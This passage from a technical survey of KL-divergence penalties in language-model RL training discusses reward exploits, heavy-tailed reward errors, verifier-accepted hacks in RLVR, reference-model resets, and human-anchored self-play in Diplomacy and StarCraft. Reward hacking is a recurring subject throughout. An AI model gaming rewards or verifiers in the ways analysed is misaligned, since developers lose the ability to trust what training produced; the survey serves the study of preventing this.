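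σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, extra movement can't buy any more true reward, whatever the algorithm. Even in the most favourable case, p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the useful budget only from about 7 nats to 13 and the maximum gain by 37%.

They tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. With noiseless labels, a curve in √(ln M) explained 97 to 99% of the variation in peak gold score. For the smallest proxy, a curve in ln M fitted almost as well. The experiments used best-of-n and reweighted samples from the reference and included no RL runs, so the results do not yet provide a method for setting β.

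### What a KL budget allows

A limit on divergence also limits how common any particular kind of response can become. Call a response an exploit if it earns a high reward without being good. Let q be the probability that the reference writes an exploit, and p the probability that the policy does. Then

p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ) ≤ KL(policy, reference).

The left side is the divergence that remains after sorting all responses into two bins, exploits and everything else. Merging outcomes can reduce the divergence between two distributions but can't increase it, so the left side never exceeds the right. The two sides are equal if the policy keeps the reference's relative probabilities within each bin, so a policy can reach the limit.

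Suppose the reference model produces an exploit in 1 of every 10,000 responses. For p = 0.086, the left side is 0.086 · ln 860 + 0.914 · ln(0.914/0.9999) ≈ 0.58 − 0.08 = 0.50 nats. A budget of 0.5 nats therefore allows the exploit to become 860 times as common. Solving for p at other budgets gives the following limits.

| Exploit's frequency under the reference | 0.1 nats | 0.5 nats | 2 nats | 5 nats |
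|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 22.2% | 58.1% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 28.2% | 61.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.2% | 5.1% | 17.9% | 41.1% |

The limit on how often a model can use an exploit falls surprisingly little when the exploit is rarer under the reference model. At a divergence of half a nat, making a one-in-10,000 exploit 100 times rarer lowers the limit only from 8.6% to 5.1% of responses. To keep the one-in-10,000 exploit below 1%, a developer would have to hold the divergence to about 0.036 nats. Ziegler and colleagues used much looser targets of 6 and 10 nats.

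These are worst cases, and a policy could use its whole budget on harmless changes of tone. But if the extra reward comes from the exploit, the optimal policy under the penalty uses the budget on the exploit. At β = 0.1, the probability of an exploit that scores 0.68 more than every other response rises from 0.01% to 8.6%, and the probability of one that scores 0.97 more rises from 0.01% to 61.5%.

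Averaging over prompts weakens the limit further. If the exploit works on only one prompt in 20, an average of 0.5 nats allows up to 10 nats on those prompts. If the reference model writes the exploit once in 10,000 responses, writing it every time takes only ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The inequality limits how often the policy exploits the reward, but not how much it earns each time. If rewards have no upper limit, a very rare exploit can dominate the average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that in some cases the KL penalty then gives no protection at all. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it.)

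"Catastrophic Goodhart" models the reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−sx) with s > 0. Suppose the error makes the reward heavy-tailed under the reference model, with a finite average. Then for any reward target and any KL budget above zero, some policy stays within the budget and has an average reward above the target. If V is light-tailed, the gain in true quality shrinks to zero along with the budget, so the average reward can be arbitrarily high with almost no gain in true quality.

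The proof raises the probability of extreme rewards. For a cutoff t, it moves just enough probability to responses scoring above t that they make up a share c/t of the total, so they add more than c to the average. The divergence is roughly (c/t) · ln( (c/t) / Pr(U > t) ). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls towards zero as the cutoff rises. For c = 10, the next table compares a heavy tail, where Pr(U > t) = 1/t³, with an exponential one, where it is e^(−t).

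| Cutoff t | Share of responses above it | KL, heavy tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

With the exponential tail, gaining ten more units of reward adds about 10 nats of KL divergence wherever the cutoff is, but with the heavy tail, the same gain soon adds almost none as the cutoff rises.

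This result needs no assumption about how V and X are related, but the reassuring counterpart requires them to be independent. If they are also both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, true quality grows without limit as β falls to zero. Kwa and colleagues show that without independence, it isn't enough for errors to average zero at every level of quality. If errors are large for mediocre responses and absent for very good and very bad ones, selecting for extreme reward yields mediocre responses.

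Real reward models don't seem to be heavy-tailed enough to make the penalty fail. Kwa and colleagues sampled 16,000 short texts from a Llama chat model and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The scores looked roughly normal, though scores for random strings of tokens were more ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-scoring strings. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of responses would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. They tested just two reward models, and a stronger search might have found strings with higher scores.

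The theorem also proves only that such policies exist. To reach one, RL would have to find responses that the reference model almost never generates, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that training would increase both the reward and the divergence. A bounded reward, such as pass or fail on a unit test, rules out the heavy-tailed case. It does not reduce the exploit frequencies in the previous table, because an exploit that passes the test still receives the full reward.

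If the reward models in Gao's experiments were also light-tailed, that does not explain the over-optimisation seen there. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward are not independent of response quality, and that the features that earn undeserved reward also tend to make responses worse.

### Size without direction

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies what the penalty can guarantee when a verifier accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones, called hacks. If training starts at the reference and follows the exact gradient, the objective never falls below its starting value, so the divergence from the reference can't exceed the rise in the acceptance rate divided by β. If the verifier accepts 30% of responses at the start and β = 0.1, the divergence is at most 7 nats. At β = 0.001, the value Shafayat and colleagues used, the bound is 700 nats,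 which is no limit in practice.

The penalty limits the size of the policy's change from the reference model but not its direction. Suppose the reference model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a correct response and 0.5 to a hack, and the policy has moved to 0.9 and 0.1. The verifier accepts both responses, so they earn the same reward. The penalty then pulls the policy back to 0.5 and 0.5, making the hack more common. Moya and colleagues give a similar example for a penalty on the ratio of two responses' probabilities.

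They also prove that no method using only the verifier's feedback can guarantee fewer hacks without also reducing correct responses. Two worlds could differ only in that the accepted responses that are correct in one are hacks in the other, and vice versa. The prompts, responses and rewards in training would be identical in both, so any penalty computed from them would produce the same update. An update that made hacks rarer in one world would therefore make correct responses rarer in the other.

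The argument assumes the reference model is the same in both worlds, which is stricter than most real cases. A model trained on good human answers probably writes correct responses more often than hacks, so the probabilities it assigns to responses are weak evidence of which ones are correct. The penalty can preserve at most the advantage the reference started with.

Stronger evidence requires checking some of the accepted responses. Moya and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to replace digits according to rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits and a prompt that included a wrong answer with those two digits correct. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of test responses, but only 2.2% were correct. When they audited a quarter of the accepted responses during training and used the results to lower the probability of known hacks, accuracy reached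 95.2%. The audits worked well here partly because the hacks were all very similar.

A policy can also move away from its reference in unhelpful ways when the reward is right. In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) trained reasoning models for many steps on a fixed batch of answers to 1,000 mathematics problems, with a penalty for moving away from the policy that had written the answers. Accuracy rose quickly and later deteriorated. Tighter constraints lowered the best accuracy without preventing the deterioration, and the tightest allowed almost no improvement. Because the problems had known answers, repeated training on stale data is a more likely cause than a faulty reward, so the result doesn't show how well the penalty works when the reward is wrong.

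The experiment by Chen and colleagues does show that divergence is a poor measure of useful change. They used the resulting model as a teacher for a fresh copy of the original, which they kept close to its starting point. The copy achieved over half of the teacher's gain (3.2 of 5.9 points) with a quarter of the divergence. This makes it harder to believe that quality depends only on divergence, as it did in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

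The divergence averages only 0.041 nats per token for the teacher and 0.010 for the copy. Over a 10,000-token solution, the teacher's adds up to 410 nats, which is too large for the limit on exploits to have any effect.

### Repairing the reward or limiting movement

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, come close to the view that the penalty is a last resort and that developers should repair the reward instead. They accept that limits on how far the model moves can help, but object that these limits suppress useful improvement and "hide the deeper question of what objective should be optimized".

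Their alternative treats the learned reward as one of many plausible rewards. For each prompt, it looks for the policy whose largest shortfall from the best possible choice, across all of these rewards, is smallest. In practice, this adds a small bonus for high-scoring responses that the policy is unlikely to produce. The method reached a peak gold score of 1.43, against 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO.

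Another repair is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add b · d · ln k to the gold score. In the earlier illustration, two rounds would add 0.94 to a peak of 1.36. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that each new reward model is as good near the current policy as the first was near the start.

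The reply is that repairs to a reward are never complete. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* that overfitting and misspecification make accurate reward models so hard to build that training also needs some restraint. The slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found supports this argument, at least for repairs that consist of adding comparisons. Audits face a similar difficulty, since the full guarantee of Moya and colleagues holds only if audits cover every hack the policy writes.

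But Miao and colleagues also find the KL penalty too restrictive. They instead penalise changes, relative to the fine-tuned model, in a single internal quantity, the drop in the size of the activations across the model's last layer. This still anchors training to the fine-tuned model, but much more loosely. On a helpfulness test, GPT-4 preferred their model's responses to those of a model trained using PPO with a KL penalty in 59% of comparisons, and preferred the KL-penalised model's responses in 11%.

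The two approaches work together. When Miao and colleagues added their penalty to InfoRM, a reward model designed to resist exploitation, GPT-4 preferred the combination to InfoRM alone by 46% to 17%. A KL penalty seems most worth keeping when the reward comes from a learned model or a language-model judge, responses are short, and the reference model rarely produces exploits. With a reliable answer key, the penalty has little to protect against and can reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues leave the penalty out of their objective, but they still measure the policy's divergence during training and use it to decide how much to distrust the reward.

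## Replacing the reference model between training rounds

Many iterated methods replace the reference model at the end of each round with the newly trained policy. The penalty in the next round then measures divergence from that policy. After the first round, it no longer measures divergence from the original reference, which is usually the version closest to human writing.

### Which model is the reference

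In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B to answer prompts and to grade its own answers. In each self-training round, the current model writes four responses to a prompt and scores each one out of 5. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on these pairs.

DPO has no separate KL term, but the reference appears in its loss. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the loss is

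−ln σ( β · [ ln(π(w)/ref(w)) − ln(π(l)/ref(l)) ] ),

where σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the policy comes to favour w over l more strongly than the reference does. In theory, DPO has the same optimum as RL with a KL penalty.

| Model | Starts from | Training | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Llama 2 70B | SFT on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 grading examples | none |
| M2 | M1 | DPO on 3,964 pairs that M1 wrote and graded | M1 |
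| M3 | M2 | DPO on 6,942 pairs that M2 wrote and graded | M2 |

Yuan and colleagues do not say which reference model they used, so the last column assumes standard DPO, where the reference is the model that the round starts from. If so, the β of 0.1 in the last round restrained the model's movement away from M2, but nothing kept it close to M1, the only model in the series trained directly on human answers.

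M3 followed instructions much better than M1. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 20.4%, up from 9.9%, though its responses were more than twice as long. Most other benchmark scores fell a little in each round. Accuracy on easy science questions went from 78.1% to 74.8% to 72.4%, on factual questions from 35.5% to 33.1% to 31.9%, and on school mathematics from 60.3% to 59.3% to 57.7%. The score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, stayed at 69%.

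Yuan and colleagues describe the scores as roughly unchanged. They caution that several of the tests compare the probabilities of fixed options, which may not reflect what the model can do. This applies to the science questions but not to the factual or mathematical ones, which the model had to answer in its own words. The losses are small, and it isn't clear that changing the reference caused them, because there was no run that kept M1 as the reference.

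### Why k rounds at β equal one round at β/k

An appendix by Ackermann and colleagues works out what repeated replacement does to the optimum. One round at strength β multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. If the result becomes the new reference and the reward stays the same, the second round multiplies by exp(r/β) again:

π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ∝ ref(y) · exp(2r(y)/β).

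After k rounds at β, the multiplier is exp(kr/β). One round at β/k with the original reference has the same multiplier and therefore the same optimum.

The three answers in the earlier example had reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 and rewards of 0, 1 and 3. Repeated rounds at β = 1 give the following results:

| Rounds | A | B | C | KL from that round's reference | KL from the original |
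|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 2.21 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 4.06 |

The second round raises the rare answer's probability from 12% to 59%, the same result that halving β would have given. A developer who monitors only the divergence from the current reference would never see it exceed 0.67 nats, although the policy ends 4.06 nats from where it began.

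Limits on exploits weaken in the same way. If the original reference writes an exploit in 0.01% of responses, a budget of 0.5 nats lets the policy raise that to 8.6%. If that policy then becomes the reference, another 0.5 nats allows 47%, and a third round allows 93%. A single budget of 1.5 nats, measured from the original reference, would allow only 22%.

The β/k result assumes that every round reaches its optimum and uses the same reward. In a self-rewarding loop, the reward changes because the grader changes. If the rewards are r₁ to r_k, the multipliers combine into exp((r₁ + … + r_k)/β), so the optimum is the same as for one round at β/k on the average reward. Averaging shrinks mistakes that the grader makes in only one round, but not those it makes in every round.

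It therefore matters a great deal whether the grader improves over the rounds. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% for M1 to 81.7% for M3. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports a four-round run of a self-rewarding baseline, using a different human-preference test. Agreement rose from 63.0% to 64.1%, fell to 60.2%, then partly recovered to 61.5%.

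Drift can be much faster if the reward changes with the policy. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop in which the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current policy, which is also the reference. At β = 1, the optimum squares every probability and rescales. The three answers go from 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 to 0.85, 0.15 and 0.0002 in one round, and A reaches 0.97 after two. After k rounds, the original probabilities are raised to the power 2ᵏ and rescaled, whereas the power would be k + 1 if the reward had stayed fixed at the original log-probabilities. The loop makes the model more confident in the answers that were already most probable, which helps only if those answers tend to be good.

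### Resets that did better than predicted

Ackermann and colleagues tested whether replacing the reference does more than weaken the penalty, which a developer could do more simply by lowering β. They used summaries of Reddit posts, with a large reward model as the gold standard and a smaller one for training. In the runs with resets, they made the current policy the reference every 200 steps.

One experiment compared a run with resets at β = 0.3 to a run with a fixed reference at β = 0.06. The formula predicts the same optimum for both after about five rounds. The rewards from the training model were similar, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets. On the same 1-billion-parameter model, resets did better than every fixed β tested.

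They also kept the original reference and lowered β to β/i in round i, which gives the same optimum as resets at every stage. This improved on a constant β but did worse than resets.

The next table shows win rates against reference responses. The gold reward model judged the summaries, and GPT-4.1 Nano judged general instruction-following.

| Task | Model | After SFT | RL, fixed reference | RL, resets |
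|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Instructions | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| Instructions | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 20.6% | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Instructions | Qwen 2.5 3B | 26.3% | 52.8% | 49.2% |

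Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains on summaries to how training progresses within a round. Just after a reset, the reward rises quickly and the gradient is large. Once the reward levels off, further training shrinks the gradient and moves the policy to a flatter region, where small random changes to its weights barely lower the reward. The reward model's errors on the policy's own responses fell at the same time. The next round therefore starts where the reward is more reliable, and the new reference keeps the policy near that region, which lowering β with the old reference would not do.

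The measurements and the finding that longer rounds worked better both fit this account. But the supporting theorem assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which doesn't hold for text generation, and flatness doesn't explain why resets failed to help on instructions. The quality of the reward model may be part of the reason. When the 1.5B instruction experiment was repeated with three different reward models, resets beat the fixed reference only with the most accurate one, by 42.4% to 38.5%.

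Resets also did little for DPO. Replacing the reference during DPO training on summaries, a method called TR-DPO, changed the win rate by less than two points in either direction. Ackermann and colleagues speculate that this is because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to avoid. So self-rewarding loops built on DPO may not get the same benefit from a new reference.

### Resetting on purpose in long runs

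ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA method for unusually long RL runs, replaces the reference model when the reward stops improving. According to Ackermann and colleagues, its developers did this because the KL penalty eventually overwhelmed the reward.

In *Scaling Up RL*, a related NVIDIA report, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following, in eight consecutive runs that took about 16,000 GPU-hours. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001. When validation scores fell or stopped rising, they made the current policy the new reference and cleared the optimiser's running averages.

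The clearest evidence for resets comes from the end of the first run. When Liu and colleagues continued that run without a reset, the score on competitive programming dropped sharply, but validation scores kept improving when they reset the reference model and continued with the same settings. Later runs also changed the data, the reward, the number of samples per problem or the maximum response length, so the final gains of 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles are weaker evidence for resets. Some of the gain on logic puzzles came from learning the required answer format, which the starting model often ignored even on easy puzzles.

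Because every reset changed both the reference and the optimiser, the experiment can't show which one mattered. It also isn't obvious that a penalty this small had come to dominate, since at β = 0.0001 a divergence of 1,000 nats lowers the reward by only 0.1. The k3 estimator in the loss may instead have begun to produce very large gradients on tokens to which the policy now gave very low probability. A reset would remove those gradients because it makes the two models' probabilities equal again.

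Liu and colleagues still favour some penalty over none. In their comparison, a penalty with a coefficient of 0.0001 helped keep the model's outputs varied, while variety fell sharply early in training without one. They suggest that arguments for dropping the penalty apply mainly to base models, and that there is more worth preserving in a model that already reasons coherently.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, using a KL coefficient of 0.001. R1-Zero, the version that went straight from pretraining to RL, trained for 10,400 steps, so it had 26 successive references, the base model and then 25 later versions of itself. DeepSeek reasoned that a policy can move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability. The paper includes no run with a frozen reference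 for comparison.

R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one response. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the base model's training on several languages, especially those two. The reward depended on the final answer and the format, so mixing languages did not lower it as long as the answer was right. A frozen reference that rarely mixed languages would have discouraged the mixing, though only weakly at this coefficient, and that effect disappears once the reference is replaced by a model that mixes them too.

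For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. DeepSeek tested this reward on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. Language consistency got steadily worse during RL without the reward but held steady with it. With the reward, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores fell slightly. That is a modest loss in exchange for readable reasoning, although the test doesn't show how much the full-size model lost.

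DeepSeek also limited how long it trained on a faulty reward, rather than relying on the KL penalty to contain it. In R1's second RL stage, it used learned preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

### Moving averages and partial returns

A moving-average reference changes gradually instead of in jumps. After each update, the reference's weights become, for example, 99% of their old values plus 1% of the policy's current ones. The human-grounded starting model also fades from this reference, because its share of the average shrinks by 1% at every update, to 37% after 100 updates and 0.7% after 500.

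If the policy's weights move steadily in one direction, this average stays about 99 updates behind. For small changes in the weights, δ, the divergence is approximately

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ,

as *EMA Policy Gradient* sets out, where the matrix F measures how sensitive the outputs are to each weight change. Doubling the gap between the two sets of weights roughly quadruples the divergence. After 1,000 steady updates, the divergence from a frozen reference would be about 100 times the divergence from the average, if the approximation held that far. The divergence from the average would stay constant from then on. A penalty toward a moving average therefore limits how fast the policy moves and puts no limit on how far it goes.

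*EMAgnet* (2026), a paper on self-play in games, cites studies in which averaged reference models improved performance and stability in RL from human feedback and other kinds of RL. It also cites evidence from ordinary deep learning that averaged weights often generalise better and give better-calibrated predictions than the latest weights. So the average may be a better model to stay near than any single recent checkpoint, even if it does nothing to preserve human-like text.

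WARP, a 2024 method, also averages weights between rounds. It trains several policies from the same starting model, averages their weights, and then moves the result part of the way back toward that starting model. Averaging keeps the changes the policies share and shrinks those found in only one. Moving part of the way back makes sense because, for small changes, the gain in reward grows roughly in proportion to the change in weights, while the divergence grows with its square. Going halfway back therefore keeps about half of the gain with a quarter of the divergence. The next round starts from the result, so the model still drifts from round to round, but more slowly.

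Elastic Reset, from 2023, resets the policy instead of the reference. As Ackermann and colleagues describe it, training maintains a moving average of the policy's weights. At regular intervals the average replaces the policy, and a new average begins from the original model. If the average keeps 99.5% of its old value at each update and resets come every 200 updates, the original model contributes 37% of the average that replaces the policy. If the policy always moved at the same speed in the same direction, its distance from the original just after a reset would level off at about 200 updates' worth of movement, however long training continued. Each reset discards some of what the policy has recently learned but keeps the original model's influence from fading.

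## Human-regularised self-play in Diplomacy and StarCraft

The benefits and drawbacks of a human anchor are easier to measure in games, because the rules determine who wins. In self-play, a program trains by playing against copies of itself, so it needs no human examples. To add an anchor, researchers train a separate policy to imitate recorded human games and penalise the program for diverging from it. This imitation policy usually stays fixed throughout training, unlike references that developers replace between rounds.

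### Chess and Go without human games

DeepMind (2017) dropped human games from the training of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that started from random moves and beat an earlier version, which had defeated a champion, by 100 games to 0. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate expert players, as described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. This network predicted professional moves better than the self-taught one, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. A larger AlphaGo Zero later won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm but added human data and hand-chosen features.

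The same approach worked for chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave their program AlphaZero only the rules. It won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, and drew the rest. During training it discovered the 12 most popular human openings.

Self-play is safe in chess and Go because they are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Every finite game of this kind has an optimal strategy that guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, choosing each option with equal probability breaks even on average against everyone, including someone who always plays paper. A program that reaches an optimal strategy through self-play therefore has the same guarantee against humans, however strange its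 moves look to them.

### StarCraft and the problem of exploration

The guarantee applies only to a program that finds an optimal strategy, and finding one can be very hard. StarCraft II, a real-time war game, offers about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a game lasts thousands of steps. A policy that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it tries aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the long sequence of actions needed to build aircraft and use them well.

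In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained a policy to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then used it as the starting point for RL. A KL penalty for diverging from the imitation policy kept human strategies in use throughout training. They also sometimes rewarded the program, AlphaStar, for following a build order sampled from a human game. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players, according to DeepMind (2019).

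To measure what each use of human data contributed, Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments on one map with one of the game's three races. The next table gives Elo ratings, where a larger gap between two ratings means a more one-sided match. A bot that never acts is rated 0, the game's built-in "Very Easy" bot is rated 418, and its "Elite" bot is rated 603.

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
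| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without RL | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, plus rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human data, the program did worse than the "Very Easy" bot. Starting RL from the imitation policy added only 84 points to imitation alone. The penalty added another 380, although the usual worry is that such an anchor holds a policy back.

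These runs were much shorter than AlphaStar's full training, so they don't prove that self-play from scratch would never work. A better exploration method might also reduce the need for human games, as happened in Diplomacy.

### Diplomacy from scratch

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support an attack by another unit, including another player's, and players rarely make progress without temporary allies. Researchers mostly study the "no-press" version, where players cannot talk and have to signal through their moves.

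Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without human data. A turn often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions, so they generated new candidates by making small changes to actions that already seemed good. In a two-player version of the game, DORA scored 78% against top human players over 26 games, after a statistical adjustment for luck. However, an opponent trained to exploit DORA beat it about 90% of the time, which shows that its strategy was not optimal.

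Results in the seven-player game were very different. Bakhtin and colleagues tested DORA against SearchBot, an earlier agent built from human games. A player's score depends on its share of the supply centres, and seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

| One copy of | Against six copies of | Score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
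| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA dominated when its copies filled the board but did worse than average among human-like agents. It also did badly among agents trained by the same method from a different random seed. This is probably because each run developed its own conventions for working together.

Suppose two allies can each attack in the north or the south, and succeed only if they choose the same place. An agent that learns through self-play to attack in the north always succeeds with copies of itself. If people choose the south 90% of the time, it succeeds with them only 10% of the time. More self-play would not reveal the problem, because every partner in training goes north.

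The guarantee requires a game to have two players as well as be zero-sum, and Diplomacy, though zero-sum, has seven. With more than two players, two can gain together at a third's expense, but only if their expectations are compatible. Self-play can still work in games with little cooperation, as it has in six-player poker. Language is at the other extreme. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that agents free to invent their own way of communicating would almost certainly not arrive at English, even with unlimited computing power.

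### Anchoring the search to human play

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) adds the anchor when choosing moves, without any RL. Its Diplomacy agent, piKL-HedgeBot, uses an imitation policy τ and a value network trained on human games. On each turn, τ proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player. The search then repeatedly adjusts all seven players' policies, with each player maximising average value minus λ · KL(policy, τ). This is the language-model objective with λ in place of β, so once the other players' policies settle, the best policy is again the reference (here τ) reweighted by exp(value/λ).

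Therefore, if τ makes one action 100 times less likely than another, the less likely action's value must be higher by λ · ln 100 for the two to end up equally likely. At λ = 0.1, that is 46 percentage points of the final score, and few moves could gain that much. At λ = 0.001, it is less than half a point, so the anchor mainly affects the choice between moves of nearly equal value.

At λ = 0.1, the search predicted human moves about as accurately as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much when playing against six copies of that policy. With a weaker anchor, at λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than unanchored search, even though unanchored search was maximising score, and predicted human moves about 6% more accurately.

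The example with two allies suggests why. North and south are equally good if both players choose the same direction, so they can follow the human convention without losing any reward. At λ = 0.1, with an imitation policy that goes south 90% of the time, players who start out evenly split will settle on south. But if they already go north more than about 64% of the time, the reward for matching outweighs the penalty and they settle on north. A penalty of this strength therefore has to be applied before self-play establishes its own convention.

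Jacob and colleagues also tested anchored search in chess and Go, using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising continuations. Guided by an imitation policy τ, this search approximately maximises value minus a KL penalty. The divergence is in the forward direction, KL(τ, policy), but they did not find the direction critical. Search raised the accuracy of move prediction by only 0.2 percentage points for chess players rated around 1100, but from 53.2% to 54.3% for those rated around 1900. Stronger players probably plan further ahead, which a pure imitation model fails to capture. Moving somewhat away from the imitation policy can therefore bring a model closer to human play.

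### A range of λ values

A single λ assumes that everyone departs from the imitation policy to the same degree. Bakhtin and colleagues instead treated λ as varying between players, with high values for those who stick to habitual moves and low values for those who calculate. They built this into both training and play for an agent called Diplodocus. On each turn after the first, it chooses a move as follows:

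1. A policy network trained by self-play proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player.
2. The search adjusts every player's policy repeatedly. Each time, it draws each player's λ at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1.
3. Diplodocus chooses its own action using λ = 0.0001, while still expecting the others to play with the whole range of λ.

Training uses the results of this kind of search to update the policy and value networks, but the imitation policy never changes. Diplodocus-Low was trained with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1.

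At λ = 0.0001, the penalty on Diplodocus's own move is almost negligible. The human data matters mainly through its predictions of the other players' moves, and through positions and values learned from games with human-like play. Diplodocus does more than find the best reply to an imitation policy. Such a policy blunders more than people do, so an agent trained to exploit those blunders would do worse than expected against real opponents.

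### The Diplomacy tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues tested their agents in 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Every game had one agent and six anonymous human players, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. The organisers paid participants by the hour to discourage collusion. Four agents played 50 games each: the two versions of Diplodocus, a retrained DORA, and BRBot, which had learned the best reply to the imitation policy.

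The next table also includes an earlier test in which the agents played with a mixed group of bots. DNVI, an agent related to DORA, started from an imitation policy and then trained without an anchor. DNVI-NPU is the same except that the original imitation policy kept proposing the actions during self-play.

| Agent | Human data in training | Score with bots | Score with people |
|---|---|---|---|
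| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting point | 15% | not tested |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting point and proposed actions | 20% | not tested |
| BRBot | Simulated opponents | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-High | Fixed anchor | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Fixed anchor | 29% | 26% |

Among the 43 participants with at least five games, including the agents, Diplodocus-High ranked first by Elo, Diplodocus-Low third, BRBot sixth and DORA 32nd. Each agent's tournament score had a standard error of three or four points. Diplodocus-High's score differed from DORA's by nearly three standard errors, but from BRBot's by less than one. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the results do not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players.

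The tournament is good evidence that human data helps with human partners, but weak evidence that a KL anchor is the best way to use that data. The methods differed more clearly in the games with bots, though five of the eight bots used the same kind of anchored search as Diplodocus, which may have favoured it. Bakhtin and colleagues also tracked how well the policies predicted human moves. DNVI started from human data but drifted away from human play as training continued, while Diplodocus-High became stronger and still predicted human moves accurately.

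Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which agent had played. All three chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about which one. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another called it very weak, perhaps because they had reviewed different games. One expert wrote that DORA misjudged what people were likely to do and ignored vindictiveness. In one game it repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack.

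### What the anchor costs

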